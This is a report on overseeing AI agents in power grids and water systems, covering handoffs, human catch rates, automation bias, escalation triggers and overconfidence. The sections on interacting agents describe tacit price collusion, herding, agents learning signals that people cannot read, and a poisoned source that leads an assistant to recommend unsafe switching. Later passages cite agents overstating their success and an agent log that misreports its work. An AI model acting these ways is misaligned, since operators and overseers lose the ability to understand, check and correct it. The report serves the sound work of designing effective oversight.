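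ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend strict boundaries and controls at every handoff between agents. They also want agents to state where the key parts of a response came from, and developers to keep unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents. When one agent delegates to another, the system should record the chain of permissions granted. An engineer who doubts the line rating could use these records to trace it back to the failed search. The agencies also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy before anyone carries them out. This check could stop an agent from cancelling an outage, but would probably not detect a wrong rating in an otherwise permitted study.

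An error can also pass from an agent system into human work. Thapa and colleagues imagine a transmission company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident records and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired duty operator accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure, and the switching puts extra stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment and recovery. The company would have to correct the original source and find every decision that relied on the wrong information.

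### From one organisation to another

#### Order, repeat, confirm

When one grid company tells another to operate equipment, a misheard word can disconnect the wrong line. *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* sets the rules for such exchanges. It is one of the mandatory reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid, and FERC (2015), the US energy regulator, approved it. The standard was partly a response to the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, after which the official investigation called for tighter communication rules, especially in emergencies.

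The central rule is three-part communication. Suppose a PJM dispatcher orders a line's owner to open a circuit breaker:

1. The PJM dispatcher gives the order and names the breaker.
2. The owner's dispatcher repeats the order, not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The PJM dispatcher confirms that the repetition is correct. If it is wrong, the dispatcher gives the order again. If there is no reply, or the other person has not understood, the dispatcher must try something else.

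The standard also requires companies to train staff before they give or receive such orders, and to use set names for equipment that connects two systems. Companies that issue such orders must check at least once every 12 months whether their staff follow the rules. FERC allows no exceptions to three-part communication in an emergency, but enforcement is more flexible at other times. Companies must normally keep voice recordings for 90 days. SnoPUD's *B Communications*, the switching rules of a public utility in Washington state, makes recorded radio the main channel for switching and recorded telephone the backup.

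FERC's order gives NERC's definition of an "Operating Instruction" as a command by "operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. A discussion of options does not count. An agent that writes "opening this breaker would relieve the overload" is offering an option, but a hurried reader in another company's control room might read it as an order. Agents should therefore label advice as such and leave commands to the dispatcher.

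The repeat-back rule applies to spoken instructions between two people. It is unclear whether the standard would treat an order sent by an agent as an Operating Instruction from the dispatcher who set up the agent or as something outside the definition. The rule does not cover written orders to a single receiver, although the requirements on language, naming and time still apply to them. A company could therefore automate its messages to another control room, lose the repeat-back check, and perhaps still comply.

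An agent that receives an order can repeat it perfectly and then act on a different breaker, because producing a sentence and calling a tool are separate operations. The repetition should come from the command that the agent is about to send, with the device, action and time in fixed fields, so that the PJM dispatcher checks the action itself. The software should lock those fields so that the agent cannot change them after confirmation.

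If an agent *sends* an order, it has to judge whether a person's paraphrase of it is correct. Someone who says "opening the north breaker" may be using a local name for the right breaker, or may have misunderstood. The agent must also recognise hesitation and know what to do when nobody answers. The receiving dispatcher needs to know which person authorised the order and how to reach them with an objection.

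Even where only people give and carry out switching commands, an agent could listen to the call and warn both dispatchers if the command, as repeated back, does not match the switching instructions. This would add a check without transferring any authority, although frequent false warnings would distract the dispatchers.

#### When one company's AI affects the others

Companies on the same grid also affect one another without any handoff. When one power station changes its output, for example, others have to adjust. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens as more of these companies use AI.

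Their model is a game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which manage the consumption of many customers, choose how much load to take on and gain from supplying it. Both face a heavy penalty if production and consumption do not match. The researchers score the whole grid as the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty for any mismatch.

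At each step the simulation cuts some players off from the communication network at random and picks one player to make a new choice. If that player is connected, it chooses action *a* with probability

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(*T* × *u*(*b*)) over every action *b* that it can consider.

Here *u* is the player's payoff and *T* sets how strongly it favours the best action. Players usually choose well but occasionally choose badly.

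Tapia and colleagues gave AI players one advantage at a time. The advantage that caused problems was being able to consider every possible action, while the other players could consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers varied the number of AI players from one to twelve of each kind, and also tried six of only one kind. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination. Scores closer to zero are better.

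| Situation | Approximate final score |
|---|---|
| A few AI players consider every action; the others consider only nearby ones | −15,000 |
| All players consider only nearby actions | −970,000 |
| Runs that settled into the poor outcome | −4,500,000 |

A few AI players with a wide choice therefore improved the result considerably. As their number grew, the grid reached a good result faster, but more runs then fell into the poor outcome. The paper is inconsistent about whether the stable case had three or six AI players of each kind, so it gives no usable threshold.

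Tapia and colleagues attribute the falls to rare bad choices. A player with the full range of actions can make a large mistake, which the next player may be unable to correct because it is of the wrong kind or too restricted. If players are limited to nearby actions, their mistakes are small enough for the next player to correct. A longer list of actions also contains more bad options, which makes a bad choice more likely under the formula. If the formula gives each bad option a thousandth of the best option's weight, a player with 10 options chooses badly about 1% of the time, and a player with 100 options about 9%.

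In the simulations, the trouble arose even without a mix of companies with and without AI. In the researchers' baseline, all players could consider every action, and runs that moved away from the best result still usually ended in the poor one. Players with fewer actions to choose from acted as a buffer. RAND's popular summary gives a different impression, because it describes operators without AI as struggling to respond to the others' unexpected moves.

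The results justify further investigation, but they are not a forecast. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The simulated grid has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The model represents AI as a change to one setting and does not include a language model or an actual agent. When Tapia and colleagues instead made AI players faster, better connected or more likely to choose the best action, they did not find the same decline. They changed only one capability at a time, so the simulations reveal little about an AI that both sees more options and chooses better among them.

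Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI to positions where a bad decision cannot do disproportionate damage. Their result also supports limiting how far an agent may change output or load in one step. Companies could agree to treat larger changes as handoffs, announcing them in advance and waiting for neighbours to confirm that they can adapt. This delay would be acceptable for a day-ahead schedule but not for a response to a sudden fault.

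#### Herding, collusion and private codes

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines the same problem through a scenario set in a future European grid. Some agents buy and sell electricity for households, groups of small power producers and large companies, while others help balance the network. The system can become unstable even if no agent malfunctions.

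In one part of the scenario, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity at once. The price rises slightly, other agents react by buying more, and news reports of the trend attract still more buyers. The price no longer reflects the cost of generation and may then collapse. In another part, one company's pricing agent raises its price a little, a competitor's agent learns that it can earn more by following, and both keep prices high, although their managers have never spoken to each other.

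For herding, Darius and colleagues cite evidence from oil markets and other trading, which shows that the mechanism is real but not that power-trading agents will produce it. For tacit collusion, they cite a simulation by Paudel and Das of competing electric-car charging stations, where an index of collusion reached 0.14 to 0.45, a level Darius and colleagues describe as moderate. The scenario is an argument about what could happen and contains no experiment.

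Darius and colleagues also consider agents that develop their own way of communicating. When developers train several agents together by reinforcement learning and reward them for joint success, the agents can settle on short signals that work for the task but mean nothing to a person. The scenario cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which agents that learned when to communicate sent up to 30–40% fewer messages in a smart grid, while voltage stayed at least as stable.

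Learned signals of this kind would make three-part communication impossible, because a dispatcher could not repeat the message or check that it had been repeated correctly. An investigator could have a complete recording and still not know what one company's agent had asked of another's. Agents based on language models usually exchange ordinary text, so the danger is greater for jointly trained control agents. Companies can avoid this problem by requiring every message between their agents to use an agreed set of fields that people can read, even if the agents must send more messages as a result.

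## How well people catch an agent's errors

Readable messages and clear handoffs protect a grid or a water system only if someone notices when the content is wrong. Approval before action and supervision with override also depend on this. In recent experiments with language-model agents, none of them in a control room, people caught between about 39% and 76% of the errors, depending on the task and on what the screen showed them.

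### What a catch rate means

The catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that reviewers notice and stop. It is *r* in the rule for deciding when review is worthwhile. Suppose a grid company's agents propose 10,000 actions a month, and 50 of them (0.5%) are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, 20 get through each month, compared with 35 if they catch 30%.

The agent's reliability can matter more than the reviewers' skill. If 0.2% of its proposals were wrong, there would be 20 errors a month. Reviewers who caught 30% of them would let 14 through, fewer than the better reviewers let through from the weaker agent. A company can therefore gain from a more reliable agent even if its staff check less carefully as a result. However, this count does not measure severity, and one wrong switching plan can do more damage than 20 wrong remarks on outage requests.

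If one proposal in 200 contains an error, a planner who reviews 50 proposals a shift sees an error about once every four shifts. Reviewing every proposal thoroughly also takes a lot of staff time. At one minute each, 10,000 proposals take 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for one person. At ten minutes each, they take a month of full-time work for ten people.

### Why people miss errors

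Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it omits. For example, an agent might recommend the second week of April for a line outage, and a planner might approve it even though the power station has written that it needs the line that week. Or the agent might fail to mention another outage nearby, and the planner might not look for one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined both incorrect and missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct advice, when people have learned to trust the automation and have had no warning that it can fail.

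People can also become complacent and check automation too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A duty operator with two alarms and a ringing telephone will probably deal with those before checking an agent that seems to be working. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can leave the agent unwatched for an hour. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

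Having too little to do also causes errors. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching something that rarely needs action, declines over time. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when mental workload falls. If so, a duty operator on a quiet night may not have more attention to spare for watching the agent. The catch rate may therefore fall on an uneventful shift as well as in a storm.

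People also understand a system less well when they are not controlling it. An engineer who runs a network study learns which lines are close to their limits, but one who reads an agent's summary learns this only if the agent included it. A 2014 meta-analysis of experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but that people coped worse when it failed. This was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, as an agent does when it recommends a remedy for an overload instead of only simulating the overload.

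Reviewers can also start approving out of habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes how each approval request uses up some of a reviewer's attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without checking properly. The reviewer still clicks "approve" every time, so the company's records look the same as if the reviewer had read every proposal.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified many of these problems decades before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Her argument has five main steps:

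1. Designers often regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever parts of a job they know how to automate.
2. People keep the remaining tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when something abnormal happens.
3. People are bad at watching. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
4. A company may have installed the computer because it decides faster or considers more factors than a person can. The person then cannot check each decision in real time, only whether the results look acceptable.
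5. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the person has had little recent practice.

It follows that the most reliable automation may require the greatest investment in training, since people so rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to a duty operator who watches an agent control equipment. It is weaker for planning work, because a planner with a month to choose an outage date can check the agent's proposal when convenient and rerun the network study. But the fourth step still applies if the company bought the agent to compare more options than a planner has time to consider.

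### Errors by experienced staff

Many experiments on automation use students, who have little experience of the work and little to lose, but professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down although other instruments showed it was running normally. Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to report a particular conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the software.

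These professionals were also in simulations, where a mistake could not hurt anyone. The results show that training and experience do not prevent automation bias, but they do not measure how often it occurs at work.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. The agent wrote the code, and participants could question the agent and read, test and correct the code before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

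Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Very few had simply trusted the automatic check.

| How far participants got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one further check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in other ways. The largest loss came from people checking the wrong thing. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A planner could similarly repeat an agent's network study with the same wrong line rating and get the same wrong result.

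Participants were poor judges of their own success. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that infrastructure operators should choose reviewers who know the grid well over those who know the agent software well.

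*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to answer everyday questions. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

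The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. The flowchart result suggests that reviewing the process can also mislead people if they judge the plan and not how the agent carried it out.

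In the third study, the researchers tested a new display based on the list of requirements. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

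*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found a larger difference when people reviewed agents' requests for approval. With a conventional prompt, they approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, catching 45%. With a chronological log of relevant facts, they approved 39, and with a display designed to show the consequences, they approved 29, catching 76%. Most of the gain came from the extra information. The log and the consequence display contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance.

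### From the laboratory to live work

These experiments measured how people check code, web searches and approval requests, but not how they check switching plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or contains no measurements. Their own study of software developers who use agents is exploratory and qualitative.

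Duty operators and planners might do better than the participants because they know their equipment, work with the same kinds of proposal for years and have far more at stake. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been important.

They might also do worse, because errors were far more common in the experiments. Half the answers in the third browser study were wrong, as were half the approval requests, whereas the invented grid company has one error in 200. In experiments where people search images for targets, they miss a larger share when targets are rare. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop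 is uncertain. If one correct result can reduce attention, a run of 199 correct results may reduce it much further.

Catch rates from programming or web searches are a poor basis for planning a control room. Even within Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. An infrastructure operator needs to measure its own rate for each type of action it expects people to review.

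### Nominal and effective control

A duty operator has nominal control of an agent if the written rules give them authority over it, and effective control if they can actually change what happens. Thapa and colleagues argue that frontier AI widens the gap between the two in critical infrastructure. People may rely too much on the AI, struggle to understand its recommendations, or be given control too late. An agent may also act faster than anyone can check and approve its decisions. Thapa and colleagues base their argument on a synthesis of published research and did not measure how often people lose control.

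Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight. For a duty operator who supervises an agent, they amount to these questions:

- Does the operator have the information that would reveal the error?
- Will they notice it among everything else on the screens?
- Will they understand what it means?
- Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene?
- Is there an intervention that would still work?

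An error can get through if any of the five conditions fails. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An infrastructure operator could therefore miss about two errors in five even if its oversight has no obvious weakness.

People can also notice an error too late to prevent harm. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. Suppose an agent makes a wrong switching move that overloads a line. An alarm sounds after 1 minute, and the duty operator understands the cause at minute 6. The supervisor agrees to reverse the move at minute 8, and the reversal takes effect at minute 12. That is soon enough to prevent damage if the line can carry the overload for 15 minutes, but too late to prevent an outage if the line can carry it for only 10.

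### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally cannot perform the oversight that oversight policies expect of them. He also argued that these policies legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and avoid asking whether the government should use the system at all.

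The same could happen at a water utility. Suppose an agent that recommends chemical doses is too unreliable to work alone, but managers accept it because the utility promises that a duty operator will approve every dose. If the operator catches only 30% of the wrong doses, the promise has made an unsafe system look acceptable.

The experiments partly support Green's first claim, because even with the best display, people let through a quarter of unsafe requests. Adding a person can also make a good system worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. A reviewer can cause such a loss by overruling correct decisions as well as missing wrong ones.

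Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can be symbolic and create an illusion of control, but argue that organisations can design it to work. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether someone holds the role. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together perform better than either alone. A company can therefore aim for reliable takeover without claiming that its staff will spot every error. In the approval experiment, showing people a log of relevant facts cut unsafe approvals from 55% to about 33%, which also supports the case for better design.

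The rule for deciding when review is worthwhile shows that a mediocre reviewer can be better than none once an agent is in use. But Green's criticism still applies to the earlier decision to use the system, which may depend on a level of protection that nobody has tested. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before it adopts the system. The same requirement would be reasonable for infrastructure operators. It would apply even where the law demands human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, because a legal duty to supervise does not make supervision effective.

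### Explanations and better displays

The evidence is mixed on whether people catch more errors when the agent explains itself, as many designers hope. Additional facts helped in the approval experiment, but the new display in the browser experiment made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

The display's green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared beside every requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. A control-room display should therefore show a tick only when a source other than the agent has confirmed that the requirement is met. In the second study, several participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. For an outage request, such a list might state that the agent assumed normal April temperatures and found no reply from the power station.

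Thapa and colleagues want explanations to help a duty operator decide whether to trust a recommendation, pass it on, override it or return to a fallback. A long account of the agent's reasoning may contain none of the details that are useful for this decision: how uncertain the result is, where the data came from, which limits the action would violate and what alternatives remain.

Better displays can also make people refuse more good proposals. In the approval experiment, refusals of legitimate requests rose from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the consequence display. If both sets of rates applied to the grid company's 10,000 monthly actions, the consequence display would catch about 15 more errors but block about 580 more correct actions. That trade-off could be worthwhile for switching plans but not for routine corrections to outage requests.

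### Independent evidence

Reviewers can catch more errors if they compare an agent's account with something the agent did not produce. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket, and a participant believed it although the basket on the screen held two. Similarly, a control room operator could read a breaker's position from its sensor instead of from the agent's report.

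Checks of this kind would also help against errors inside a chain of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. The agents detected a problem in about a third of the runs but never fixed it. The paper favours controls that read the ignored evidence and compare the agents' beliefs with the actual environment.

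Grid engineers already work this way to some extent. According to Mussi and colleagues, they look for solutions manually and verify them in simulations. A simulation is a useful check on an agent only if the engineer gets the inputs from a source other than the agent. Asking the agent to check its own work is a much weaker check. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did this without knowing which risks the agent had tested.

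Suppose an automatic comparison with equipment records catches 60% of the grid company's 50 monthly errors. Twenty remain, and reviewers who catch 30% of those let 14 through. Without the comparison, the same reviewers would let 35 through. The actual number missed with both checks is likely to be somewhat higher than 14, because errors that pass an automatic check may also be harder for people to see.

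### Planted errors

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch an agent's errors by inserting proposals with known errors among the agent's real ones. Airport security services similarly use software to add images of fictitious weapons to luggage X-rays. For outage requests, the test might change a line rating or remove a connected line from the list. The software must hold every planted proposal in a separate test path, so that approving one cannot change a real request or operate equipment.

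The planted errors should resemble those the agent makes, and most should be silent, because a test with obvious errors would only show that reviewers can spot obvious ones. The company also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

Telling reviewers what they missed may help them improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that did not receive the results.

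Planted errors also affect the catch rate they are used to measure. If the company adds 50 to a month with 50 real errors, reviewers see an error about once in 100 proposals instead of once in 200. This may keep them more alert, which helps as long as the tests continue. If the company tests for one month and then stops, the measured rate will probably be higher than the rate in the months that follow.

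### Rotation and fewer approvals

Staff can alternate between reviewing an agent's work and doing the same work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to people intermittently as an established way to prevent complacency. For example, a planner might handle every tenth outage request without the agent. This would also help the planner retain planning skills and produce work to compare with the agent's. The research concerns older automation, so the effect on people who review language-model agents is unknown. Moving people between desks without changing the task may relieve boredom, but it adds handoffs and does not give them practice.

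Asking people to approve fewer actions could help more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because tired reviewers catch fewer errors. For example, if the grid company's reviewers checked all 10,000 actions and caught 30% of the 50 errors, they would catch 15. If they instead checked 2,000 actions containing 40 of the errors, and had enough time to catch 60% of those, they would catch 24.

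The advantage depends on how many of the errors are among the 2,000 actions chosen for review. If there were fewer than 25, the reviewers would catch fewer errors than before, even at the higher rate. In the same paper, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of the other 8,000 actions and limit the agent's permissions so that none of them can cause serious harm.

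## When an agent must pass a decision to a person

If people review only some of an agent's actions, the operator needs a way to select which ones they see. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge when a set condition arises. An infrastructure operator has to decide in advance what triggers an escalation, who receives it, what the message contains, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if nobody answers. An addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard lists documented escalation pathways among the ways government agencies can oversee agents.

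### Five triggers

| Trigger | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the consequence | An agent proposes moving an outage that affects a hospital | Works even if the agent is confidently wrong | Sends many correct proposals to people |
| Departure from known conditions | An ice storm, when all the tests took place in mild weather | Catches cases where past accuracy means little | Someone has to define the known conditions |
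| Disagreement between instruments or agents | Two chlorine analysers give different readings | Needs no judgement from the agent | Misses errors that both sources share |
| A reached limit | The agent has used up its daily allowance of schedule changes | Easy to test and enforce | Harm can occur below the limit |
| The agent's own uncertainty | The agent is 60% confident that it has the right line | Can flag cases that no rule foresaw | Fails when the agent is wrong but confident |

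Ordinary software outside the agent can check the first four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so an irreversible action goes to a person however confident the agent is. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions beforehand by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

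Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448 for handling unfamiliar conditions. This safety standard requires designers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it leaves them and trigger a safe fallback. For an agent that handles outages, those conditions might include a network model less than a day old and no storm warning.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a proposal is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to predict whether agents would succeed at software repairs. All three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. Two instruments that work on different physical principles are a better check.

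A trigger can also come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. When a question was beyond the agent's abilities, staff could usually compensate, though it took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer had become upset. A trigger set at a power line's limit has the same problem, because the duty operator gets the case when few remedies remain.

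### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Under selective prediction, an agent acts only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the cheapest threshold. It is the earlier rule for when review pays, simplified by assuming that the person catches every error. If *q* is the agent's chance of being right, escalation is cheaper when

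*q* < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

At the earlier figure of $650 per review, an agent should escalate when its confidence is below about 97% if an error would cost $20,000, and below 99.97% if it would cost $2 million. For the larger loss, a fixed ceiling is still safer.

If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the threshold for the $20,000 loss falls to about 95%. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points will act too often, because a 97% threshold lets it act when its real chance is only 87%. The expected loss in such a case is $2,600, four times the cost of asking.

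DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case, then let it act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change how many cases reach the duty operator without changing any rule.

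One of the models, GPT-5-mini, improved considerably when it was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating and was given more time to reason. Its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. Training on worked examples taught another model to apply the rule for escalating, but not to judge its own chance of being right. Its share rose to 100% when its instructions included an accuracy figure, but fell to about 84% without the figure, when it invented accuracy estimates.

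*Learning to defer* also accounts for how well the person would do. Suppose an agent is 80% likely to identify a pump fault correctly, but a duty operator who cannot see the pump is only 60% likely to. Deferring to the operator would make a correct answer less likely. Deferring to a planner who can telephone the power station and get a certain answer may be worthwhile even if the agent is 95% likely to be right.

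*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that most research on deferring to people studies one model and one person, with the rule for deferring learned from past expert decisions. An infrastructure operator will have few such records for rare faults. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns while in use and gets human feedback only on the cases it passes on. It also lets the penalty for deferring vary, because experts may already be busy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the person's accuracy change as work accumulates and sets a minimum and maximum workload.

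### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A well-calibrated agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. An agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to the cases it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

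Kaddour and colleagues had agents attempt 100 software repairs, then asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate whether each repair had worked. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents rated their confidence in their answers to questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had a model estimate its chances of solving open mathematical conjectures before it attempted them.

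| Source | Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol, answers given with 90–100% confidence | 98.5% | 82.9% |
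| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The conjectures are an extreme test because they are far harder than infrastructure work and the model had included only problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates still helped to rank them, with a discrimination score of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70.

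In the software repairs, confidence scores were close to guessing at separating successes from failures, with discrimination of 0.51 to 0.58. Confidence usually fell as GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a drop in confidence would have been a poor trigger for passing the decision to a person. Asking the second agent to look for faults worked better. With that instruction, the share of failed repairs given a confidence of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

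A company can correct an agent's overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this kind of correction almost removed the average gap between the two. But it cannot make an agent better at telling good proposals from bad ones. If an agent rates both alike, the corrected estimate will be near 35% for nearly every proposal, and the company can't use it to decide which ones to escalate.

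*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, although most could tell the tasks they would complete from those they would fail better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of success, so their poor decisions came mainly from errors in those estimates.

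Results are better for single questions than for agents' tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for the one human tester. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' judgements fit their stated confidence better than older models' did, at least with the paper's own prompts. One likely reason agents do worse is that their tasks have many steps, any of which can fail.

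Researchers are also trying to get better estimates of success from agents. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success more accurately from a model's internal calculations than from its outputs. A utility that rents a commercial model usually cannot see those calculations. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for accurate confidence during training. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. Both studies used fairly small models on programming tasks or text games.

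None of these tests took place in a control room. Once an agent's confidence has been checked against results for a type of task, the tests support using it to decide which cases people should see first, but not letting high confidence cancel another trigger.

### Why most escalations can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. If the grid company's agents propose 10,000 actions a month, of which 0.5% are faulty, a check that detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound actions would flag about 48 faulty actions and 498 sound ones.

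| | Actions | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Sound | 9,950 | 497.5 | 9,452.5 |
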